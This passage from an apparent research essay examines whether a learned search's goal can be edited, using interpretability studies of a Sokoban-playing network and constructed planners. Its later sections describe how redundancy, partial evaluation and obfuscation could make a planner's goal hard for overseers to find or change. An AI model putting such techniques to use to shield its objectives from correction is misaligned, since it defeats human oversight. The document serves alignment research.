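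How much competence an engineer needs to preserve depends on what the system is for. Wentworth basically accepted Xu's claim about specialized systems but said those systems wouldn't be the generally capable ones that pose most of the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also replied to Xu, thought retargeted AIs might pursue human values inefficiently but still "well enough to save the day", because he didn't expect much competition from AIs that nobody had retargeted. Xu answered that even moderate competition would matter, since he was imagining a gap like the one between an older generation of machine learning and modern training, not merely a tenfold one.

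Evan Murphy suggested a use for interpretability that avoids the problem. If engineers could find a model's search and identify its target, they could restart training and steer the model towards a better target before one became fixed. The new heuristics would then develop together with the new goal. This would take much more compute than an edit, but perhaps less than a full training run for each attempt, because the engineers could stop as soon as they saw the wrong target forming.

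## A Sokoban network that plans for a fixed objective

Evan Murphy's suggestion depends on finding a search inside a network and identifying its objective. Researchers have done much of this for a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

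Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They built no planning algorithm into it and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning "to discover the capacity to plan". The network's memory has the same layout as the board. The memory consists of 96 channels across three layers, and each channel holds a number for every square. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, making nine rounds of calculation that each mostly combine information from neighbouring squares.

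Other researchers have since trained their own copies of the network and examined their internals. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 playing area. The network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. A player who finishes in 30 moves without pushing a box off a target earns 11 points, and one who takes 40 moves earns 10.

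They also gave the trained network "thinking steps" at the start of a level, during which it receives the same position repeatedly and its moves have no effect. Six of these steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. Even without them, the network often walks in a small circle before an irreversible push, which gives it more time to calculate. This behaviour is consistent with search, but also with any other calculation that takes several rounds to settle.

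### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent is planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This is close to the process definition of search.

To test the first condition, they trained linear probes on the network's memory. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Its only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. On the second layer, the probes scored above 0.91 for every direction, where 1 is perfect. Probes given only what was on the square scored at most 0.31. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, often within the first few moves.

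The evidence for evaluation consists mainly of examples. In one hand-made level, the network's first plan takes a box down a corridor by the shortest route, which would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few rounds, the arrows change to a longer route. In other levels, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, then change to lead one of the boxes to a different target.

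Bush and colleagues also built levels with one box at the entrance to a corridor and another at the far end. The box at the entrance is next to a target, but pushing it there blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. A search that works back from the far end would need more time in a longer corridor, whereas a learned rule against blocking corridors could presumably apply at once, whatever the length.

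For the third condition, they designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. In some, the choice was the agent's own path, and in others it was the route of a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probes' vector for "never" to the memory of every square on the short route, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each kind, and the table gives success rates in per cent:

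| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The stored plans therefore control the agent's behaviour, although the results for random vectors varied widely. Similar edits could also help the network solve levels. In another 200 corridor levels, none of which it solved without thinking steps, adding a single planned step at the corridor's entrance often led it to push the first box aside and finish the level. The network had to produce the rest of the plan itself.

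### How routes grow and disappear

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted, with low confidence, that the network searches. Their definition of search was close to the process definition, and they had found neither a stored value for each plan nor several plans present at once. The benefit of thinking steps also didn't track the number of positions that A* search would examine in a level.

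A more detailed study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found instead that the plan is visible in the network's activations without a probe. Of the 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", in which activity at a square shows where a box or the agent will move from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the plan can include two boxes that cross the same square at different times.

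To check this, they erased the information a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. The other 37 channels evidently help too, and 21 of them have no clear interpretation.

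Taufeeque and colleagues then used the network's weights to explain how the plan forms. One of their examples is a 20 × 20 level, larger than any in training, with a single box and target:

1. The network marks squares next to the box and the target, using weights that respond to those objects on the board.
2. In each round, other weights copy the marks to the next square. One route grows forward from the box while another grows backward from the target.
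3. The backward route reaches a junction, where it can continue upwards or turn left. The weights that continue a line are larger than those that turn a corner, so the upward branch becomes more active and suppresses the left one.
4. The upward branch hits a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall.
5. The second wall produces negative values. The weights that extend routes also carry these values back along the failed branch and erase it.
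6. With the upward branch weakened at the junction, the left branch can grow. It eventually meets the route from the box, which completes the plan.

When the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive, the network drew a route through the wall. They tried the same change on cases, taken from 512 levels, where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. It prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. They suggest the second figure is lower because negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between routes.

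A simpler level shows how the network makes that choice. A box can reach its target equally fast by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appear in the memory at first. The channels for different directions inhibit each other on the box's square, so the more active route soon eliminates the other. Removing the connections between the two channels leaves both routes in the memory.

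The network meets the process definition about as well as breadth-first search does. It generates partial routes at run time, extends several of them in parallel, drops those that fail and selects among the rest. Nobody has found the separate stored value for each plan that the 2024 paper looked for, but a route's level of activity partly serves that purpose. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four other copies of the network. They still can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes which route it selects.

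Bush and colleagues also ran the blocked-route test that was impossible in Mini and colleagues' mazes. After the first move, they placed a new wall across a planned route. In all five examples they show, the network formed a new plan that avoided the wall. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network used it in three of five examples. They conjecture that it missed the others because it sometimes treats a route as finished and stops searching. These examples were chosen, so they don't give a success rate. But walls never moved during training, so the network probably had no stored response to these changes.

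### Moving the targets

The network reads the targets from the board, and their positions varied between training levels. Specifying a new position for a target within the playing area takes at most six bits, and those bits don't specify which pushes will get a box there. The network solves 99.3 per cent of ordinary test levels but only 42.8 per cent of hard ones. The walls and boxes also differ between these levels, so the figures don't measure $R$ for target positions alone. But they suggest that $R$ is high when the level is easy and falls when a new target makes the puzzle hard.

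The network can also draw routes in levels with five or six boxes and targets. It even draws routes when the board has no agent to push the boxes, although in some of these levels the plan later disappears. Bush and colleagues infer that the goal of its search is to connect boxes to targets.

The board also has no way to specify which target the agent should fill next. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next target, then edited the network's memory to make the probe predict a different one. The agent's behaviour followed the edit in only 4.6 per cent of cases, or 13.2 per cent by a more generous count. The same kind of edit to a box's direction worked in 49.3 per cent, or 82.5 per cent by the generous count. The network may not store a choice of next target, and the order may instead result from the routes it has drawn. It is also possible that the edit missed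 a choice stored in some other form, because this probe was much less accurate than the one for box directions.

It might be easier to plant a false target in the network's memory and leave the board unchanged, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. Eight channels mainly show where targets, boxes or the agent are. According to an informal note in the 2025 paper, disabling one channel that marks targets changed 18 of 20 levels. But the paper's interventions overwrite planned moves rather than target positions, so it is still unknown whether the network would plan a route to a target that exists only in its memory.

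### Why the shorter route wins

The training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every move, so a search that represented the training objective would give longer routes lower values. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the path channels. The network extends each route only a few squares at a time, so a short one usually connects the box to the target first. A completed route becomes more active and suppresses the others. The preference for short routes is therefore built into the weights that extend routes.

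They tested this explanation on a level with a route of 13 squares on the left and one of 7 on the right. Before the first move, they wrote most of both routes into the network's memory, leaving each two squares short. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which arrived with higher activity. When they left three squares missing on the left and two on the right, the network chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how much of each route remained to be drawn, not on its total length.

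The paper doesn't report how many activations this edit changed, but it filled in 11 squares of the long route and 5 of the short one, so it changed at least 16. At two bits for each direction, that comes to 32 bits, while the complete long route takes only 26, so the edit contains more information than the plan it produces. The edit is a good test of how the network chooses, but it doesn't retarget the search, because it supplies nearly all of the answer. It also applies to only one level, and the network remains just as likely to take the short route in the next.

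Bush and colleagues' edits are a little closer to retargeting. Marking squares with "never" is like giving the agent an extra goal of staying off them, and the agent still has to find its own way to the boxes. But the researchers marked the entire short route and indicated where the long one starts. Without the "never" marks, the edits worked less well, particularly for the agent's own path.

Changing the preference would mean changing the weights. On very large boards, routes fade before they connect, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that multiplying the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level. (With a factor of 1.4, the plan for that level got stuck in a loop.) This edit lets the network plan over longer distances without changing what it plans for. Making all routes grow faster or slower wouldn't reverse the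 preference either, since the shorter one would still tend to connect first. To choose the longer route, the network would have to wait until both were complete and then compare their lengths, and no mechanism for this is known in the path channels.

Breadth-first search has a similar limitation, because no change to its goal test will make it return the longest route. But a programmer can find the queue in the code and rewrite it. The Sokoban network's preference is spread over many weights, which also build and erase plans.

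The race is a reasonable substitute for the penalty on moves. Even the bias towards straight lines helps, because whenever a box changes direction, the agent must take at least two extra steps to get behind it. The network may also hold some information about length elsewhere, since Taufeeque and colleagues think the output that predicts future reward probably counts the active squares in the path channels. But that output is used to train the network and doesn't choose its moves.

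### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In their view, the network has an internal planning process and a learned value function, which differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for moves. They call this difference benign.

The claim is reasonable if a mesa-optimizer only needs to search for plans that do well by a standard of its own. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, which the network does only partly. It explicitly represents where the targets are, but the rule "connect a box to a target, by whichever route is ready first" isn't stored anywhere an engineer could overwrite it. The rule results from the weights that start routes at boxes and targets, and from the competition between those routes. Breadth-first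 search also meets this requirement imperfectly, so it would be odd to reject the network for this reason alone. Still, even if the network counts as a mesa-optimizer, it lacks the single replaceable objective that John Wentworth's plan calls for.

Thomas Bush later wrote in *Searching for Goals* that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible, but he didn't explain why. The claim is too strong if it includes the positions of targets, though it is more plausible for other kinds of goal. Every training level rewarded the same thing, so training didn't push the network to learn a separate input for what it should do with the boxes.

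But Sokoban allows other goals. A person could ask for the targets to be filled in a certain order, for the longest route, or for every box to stay off the targets. Retraining with a different reward can also change what the network does. When Taufeeque and colleagues penalized standing still less than moving during training, the network spent more of its pauses standing still and less of them walking in circles. But this result came from retraining, so it is little evidence of what a small edit could do.

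A person can turn some unfamiliar goals into familiar ones, for example by drawing a target on the square where they want a box. But the goal of keeping boxes off the targets can't be expressed by drawing targets. An engineer could try reversing the sign of the values that start routes at targets, but negative values erase routes in this network, so it would probably make no plans for the boxes rather than plan to keep them away. None of the experiments described here tested this.

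## Search programs built so that no small edit changes their goal

Nobody knows whether some untested edit would give the Sokoban network a new kind of goal. The question is easier to answer for a program that people wrote and can read. Breadth-first search on the first walled grid is retargetable because its code stores the goal in a single variable. A programmer can rewrite the code so that the variable is missing, duplicated or hard to find. The rewritten planners below are constructed examples, so they show what is possible but not what training is likely to produce.

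### Removing the goal variable

Partial evaluation is a way of rewriting a program once some of its inputs are known. Futamura (1999), in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, a revised reprint of a 1971 paper, describes the procedure: carry out every calculation that needs only the known values, and leave the rest as it is. One of his examples is

$$f(x,y)=x(x\cdot x+x+y+1)+y\cdot y.$$

If $x$ is always 1, this becomes $1\cdot(3+y)+y\cdot y$, which takes four operations instead of seven and no longer contains $x$. Changing it to the version for $x=2$ is a small edit that replaces the 1 with 2 and the 3 with 7, but the editor must first calculate the 7.

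Futamura wanted to turn interpreters into compilers. An interpreter takes another program as input and runs it. Partially evaluating the interpreter for one such program gives a compiled version, which runs that program and no other. A planner that accepts any goal can become a planner for one goal in the same way:

```
plan(goal, start):
    queue = [start]
    while queue is not empty:
        cell = remove first cell from queue
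        if cell == goal: return the route to cell
        add cell's unvisited neighbours to queue

plan_1_5(start):
    queue = [start]
    while queue is not empty:
        cell = remove first cell from queue
        if cell == (1,5): return the route to cell
        add cell's unvisited neighbours to queue
```

The second program has no goal variable, but it still extends several routes at once and returns the first to reach the goal. It is just as easy to retarget, since a programmer only has to change (1,5) to (5,1). Futamura notes that the simplest kind of partial evaluation only substitutes the known values. His full algorithm could do no more than that with the goal test, because the test also depends on `cell`, which depends on the unknown start.

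A programmer could go further by hand and write a separate block of code for each of the 20 open cells:

```
visit_1_5:  return the route to (1,5)
visit_2_5:  add (1,5) and (3,5) if unvisited; visit next cell in queue
...
visit_5_1:  add (4,1) and (5,2) if unvisited; visit next cell in queue
```

Now no test refers to the goal. The program searches for (1,5) only because that cell's block ends the search and the other 19 blocks continue it. Changing two lines is still enough to retarget it to (5,1), though the edit is harder to recognise than before. The block for (5,1) has to return its route, and the block for (1,5) has to continue to (2,5).

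More partial evaluation makes the edit larger but also removes the search. If the evaluator is given the map and the start as well as the goal, it can do all the searching in advance and leave only a list of eight moves. Doing this for every start gives a table of 19 moves, which is just precomputed search. A* could still search while storing distance estimates for the old goal, so a full edit would have to replace those estimates too, as with Stockfish's heuristics.

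### A goal stored 101 times

Redundancy makes the edit larger without moving any of the search out of run time. Suppose the planner stores its goal in 101 places and uses the most common value:

```
goals = [(1,5), (1,5), ..., (1,5)]        # 101 entries
...
if cell == most_common(goals): return the route to cell
```

If someone changes 50 of the entries to (5,1), the planner still goes to (1,5), because 51 entries are unchanged. Retargeting it takes 51 changes, or about 255 bits at five bits per entry. A complete set of stored moves for the new goal takes only 38 bits, so any size limit that allowed this edit would also allow an edit that contained all of those moves.

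If an edit can change at most 50 stored goal entries, the planner's retargetability $R$ is 1/20, because (1,5) is the only goal it can pursue. The ordinary planner's $R$ is 1 under the same limit. The two planners examine the same cells in the same order and return the same routes. They differ only in how they store the goal, so whether a search program is retargetable can depend on something that doesn't affect its search.

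If edits may also change the code, a programmer can retarget the majority-vote planner by replacing `most_common(goals)` with (5,1). Running 101 complete planners and following the most common route doesn't prevent this, because a programmer could change the goal in one planner and then make the last line follow only that planner.

Removing the weak spot requires that no single part of the system combine the copies. A tree is a natural example. *The ground of optimization*, an essay about systems that tend towards a small set of target states despite disturbances, calls such a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it different target states. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because a few memory registers hold the destination, a ball rolling into a valley generally is not, and a tree is in between. To change the shape of the tree's leaves, someone would have to alter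 the genetic code in all of its cells at the same time, because each cell has its own copy.

Planners could have the same protection as a tree, which doesn't plan. For example, 101 small robots could push a crate across the grid, each with its own planner and its own copy of the goal. The crate would move whichever way most of them pushed, so no line of code would count the votes. An editor who could change only the software would have to change it in 51 robots to redirect the crate.

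Trained networks sometimes duplicate a target too. The maze network tracked the cheese in at least 11 channels, but editing only one often redirected the agent, so the duplication protected the target much less than a majority vote would.

### Hiding the edit

A designer could also leave the edit small and make it hard to find. Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. (Programmers often manage this by accident. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs".)

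In a paper first published in 2001, Barak and colleagues studied a strict standard for obfuscated code called the virtual black box. Code meets this standard if anything people can efficiently compute from it, they could also compute just by running the program on inputs of their choice. Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program. They constructed a family of programs for which anyone with a working version of the code can efficiently recover the original source, while someone who can only run the program on chosen inputs learns practically nothing about it.

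They describe the family as "somewhat contrived", and the proof leaves open whether more restricted classes of useful programs can meet the standard. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an engineer can find the goal in an obfuscated planner, or that a designer can hide it. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* reports that people have broken many obfuscation schemes in practice, including the one that protected DVDs.

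A planner's goal is hardly a secret, because anyone can run the planner and see where the route ends. This section is about whether they can change that goal. Canetti and Varia's *Non-Malleable Obfuscation* shows that hiding a program and protecting it from changes are different problems. Its example is a login program for three students, Alice, Bob and Charles. One way to obfuscate the program is to combine three subroutines, each of which accepts one password without revealing it. Alice can't read Bob's password, but if she replaces a subroutine that rejects her own, she has a good chance of locking him out.

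Canetti and Varia construct obfuscators that prevent this sort of tampering, but only for programs that accept a fixed number of secret inputs. The obfuscators also rely on an idealized random function that all parties can use. These results don't cover planners.

*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, by Wichs and Zirdelis, seems to come closer. It shows how to hide a program that calculates $f(x)$ and checks whether the result equals a target $y$, much like the test "is this cell G?" The guarantee requires $y$ to be hard to guess, but here anyone can try all 20 open cells. A larger grid wouldn't help, because the guarantee implies that someone who knows nothing else about $y$ can't find any input that passes the test, and a working planner finds one every time it runs. So the test can't stay hidden in this sense from anyone who has the planner.

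A weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same length and always give the same output. Three programs meet these conditions if they use the same map and the same rule for breaking ties, and are padded to the same length: the planner with one copy of the goal, the planner with 101 copies, and a table that stores the route to (1,5) from every start. After this kind of obfuscation, no efficient editing method could retarget one noticeably more often than another, because the difference in success rates would tell them apart. The ease of retargeting the obfuscated code would therefore be no evidence of whether the original program searched or looked up its answers.

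These results all concern what people can find efficiently. $R$ depends on whether a suitable edit exists, so hiding the edit doesn't lower $R$. If the program is short and the edit is tightly limited in size, someone could also find it by trying every possible edit. A program of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, and there are about 85 billion ways to flip three of them, which a computer testing a million versions a second would get through in a day. Flipping five bits gives about 270 quadrillion versions, which would take the same computer more than 8,600 years. Hiding the edit well could therefore stop an engineer from carrying out John Wentworth's plan, even though the planner is retargetable by definition.

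### Turning the map instead

An editor can change what the planner does by putting a wrapper around it, without altering the code inside. In another of Canetti and Varia's examples, Alice plays a prank by making the login program accept her officemates' passwords only when they follow the words "Alice is great". She writes a wrapper that removes those words and passes the rest to the original program. No obfuscation can prevent this, because the wrapper only needs to run the program.

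The same trick works on a planner that takes a map as input and always goes to the top-right corner. Suppose the editor wants it to go from S to T on the map on the left. The wrapper turns the map through 180 degrees before the planner receives it:

```
  Real map           Map given to the planner
  S . . # .          . . . . G
  . # . # .          . . . # .
  . # . . .          . . . # .
  . # . . .          . # . # .
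  T . . . .          . # . . S
```

The planner returns four moves up. The wrapper reverses each one, so the robot makes four moves down, which is the shortest route to T. This works whether the planner stores its goal once or 101 times, and whether or not anyone can read its code.

Rotations can send this planner to any of the four corners, so they give an $R$ of 4/20. If the map is a list of which cells connect, the wrapper can instead swap the names of two cells. For example, if it swaps the names of (1,5) and (5,3), the planner finds a shortest route to the real (5,3). This works for every open cell and raises $R$ to 1.

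The majority-vote planner is therefore a counterexample if editors may change only its stored goals, but not if they may also change its inputs and outputs. The definition of a small edit does include changes to a few inputs. The edited robot takes a shortest route to where the editor wants it, even if one could object that the planner still has its old goal and merely has a false map.

Redirecting the planner by rotating its map is harder when the planner has other sources of information. If it also had a compass, the wrapper would have to change the compass readings so that they matched the rotated map. If it built its map from several cameras, the wrapper would have to alter all the images consistently, which might no longer be a small edit.

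Renaming cells also can't change every part of the objective. It leaves the length of each route the same, so a planner that prefers short routes will still prefer them, as the Sokoban network does.

### Planners that set themselves subgoals

If Wentworth is right, some retargetability inside a search is unavoidable. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento. Each of these is another route-finding problem, so the planner can call the same search again with a different destination. The search then needs a settable goal, even if the planner as a whole only ever plans trips to Seattle. Wentworth thinks training favours this design because one reusable search is more compact than many separate ones. In his reply to Rohin Shah, he explained that engineers would retarget only the outermost call and let the search set its own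 subgoals.

Breadth-first search shows that searching doesn't strictly require aiming at subgoals. By the time it reaches G on the walled grid, it has found shortest routes to at least 17 other cells, so in a sense it has solved many subproblems. It reached those cells because they were next in the queue, without ever setting any of them as a goal. The version with the built-in goal can do the same without a goal variable.

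Wentworth's argument is about efficient search, though, and breadth-first search is inefficient on large problems. If every step offers three new options and the goal is 20 steps away, there are about 3.5 billion routes of that length. A planner that knows a halfway point can do two ten-step searches instead, with a total of only about 118,000 routes.

In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured a benefit of this kind in simulated control tasks, such as pushing an object or moving between two rooms. A trained network predicts how the scene will change after five actions. The planner evaluates 300 candidate sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to a target image, and generates new candidates similar to those. It repeats this up to 30 times before acting.

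Normally the target is the final goal. Liu and colleagues instead looked through recorded runs for a stretch that began like the current scene and ended like the goal, and used the image five actions into it as the target. On all four tasks, two rounds of search towards such a target succeeded more often than 30 rounds towards the final goal.

They also give a mathematical example of why more search may not help. The planner moves along the curve $(s,s^2)$ towards the point where $s=2$. Each action can increase $s$ by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. It scores each position by its squared distance from the goal,

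$$D(s)=(s-2)^2+(s^2-4)^2.$$

At $s=-1$ the score is 18. Five full steps forward take the planner to $s=-0.375$, where the score is worse, at about 20.5. Every smaller advance also worsens the score, so the planner never leaves $s=-1$, even though it predicts perfectly and compares all its options. It does move if it is given a nearby target on the curve.

This supports Wentworth's view that subgoals are useful, but not the claim that an efficient search has to call itself. The planner didn't choose its targets, which came from recorded runs. It also accepted any target image from the start, so the study couldn't show whether a search with a fixed goal would have needed one. Even without subgoals, breadth-first search avoids the trap in the example because it doesn't reject steps that lead away from the goal.

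The stored runs did much of the work too. The table shows average success rates in per cent, first from the recorded starting positions and then after a few actions had displaced the scene:

| Method | Recorded starts | Displaced starts |
|---|---|---|
| Search towards the final goal | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| The model's usual planner, 25 actions at a time | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Search towards an intermediate target | 59.8 | 55.1 |
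| Repeating actions from the closest recorded run | 83.0 | 65.6 |

The last method did best, even though it doesn't compare predicted outcomes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this method could use the recorded actions while the searches in the table had to find their own. But the result shows that the intermediate targets came from a very good source. The planner also received the number of actions between the start and the goal in the original recording, which helped it find a suitable stretch.

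Even a planner that uses subgoals can lack a settable goal if the subgoals are known in advance. Futamura's partial evaluation algorithm makes a separate version of a piece of code for each set of known values, and reuses that version when those values recur. If a planner for trips to Seattle always went through the same five cities, the algorithm could produce a separate search for each leg, with its destination built in. This stops working when the planner has to choose its subgoals at run time, because it then has to pass them to the search as values. Wentworth's argument is strongest for planners that do this, which probably include any planner that has to handle unfamiliar situations.

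But a settable subgoal doesn't make the outermost objective settable. A delivery planner might run a route search for each address while trying to minimize its vans' daily fuel use. An engineer could send a van to a different address by changing one value, but the preference for saving fuel might be spread through the rules that order the addresses, where no small edit could replace it.
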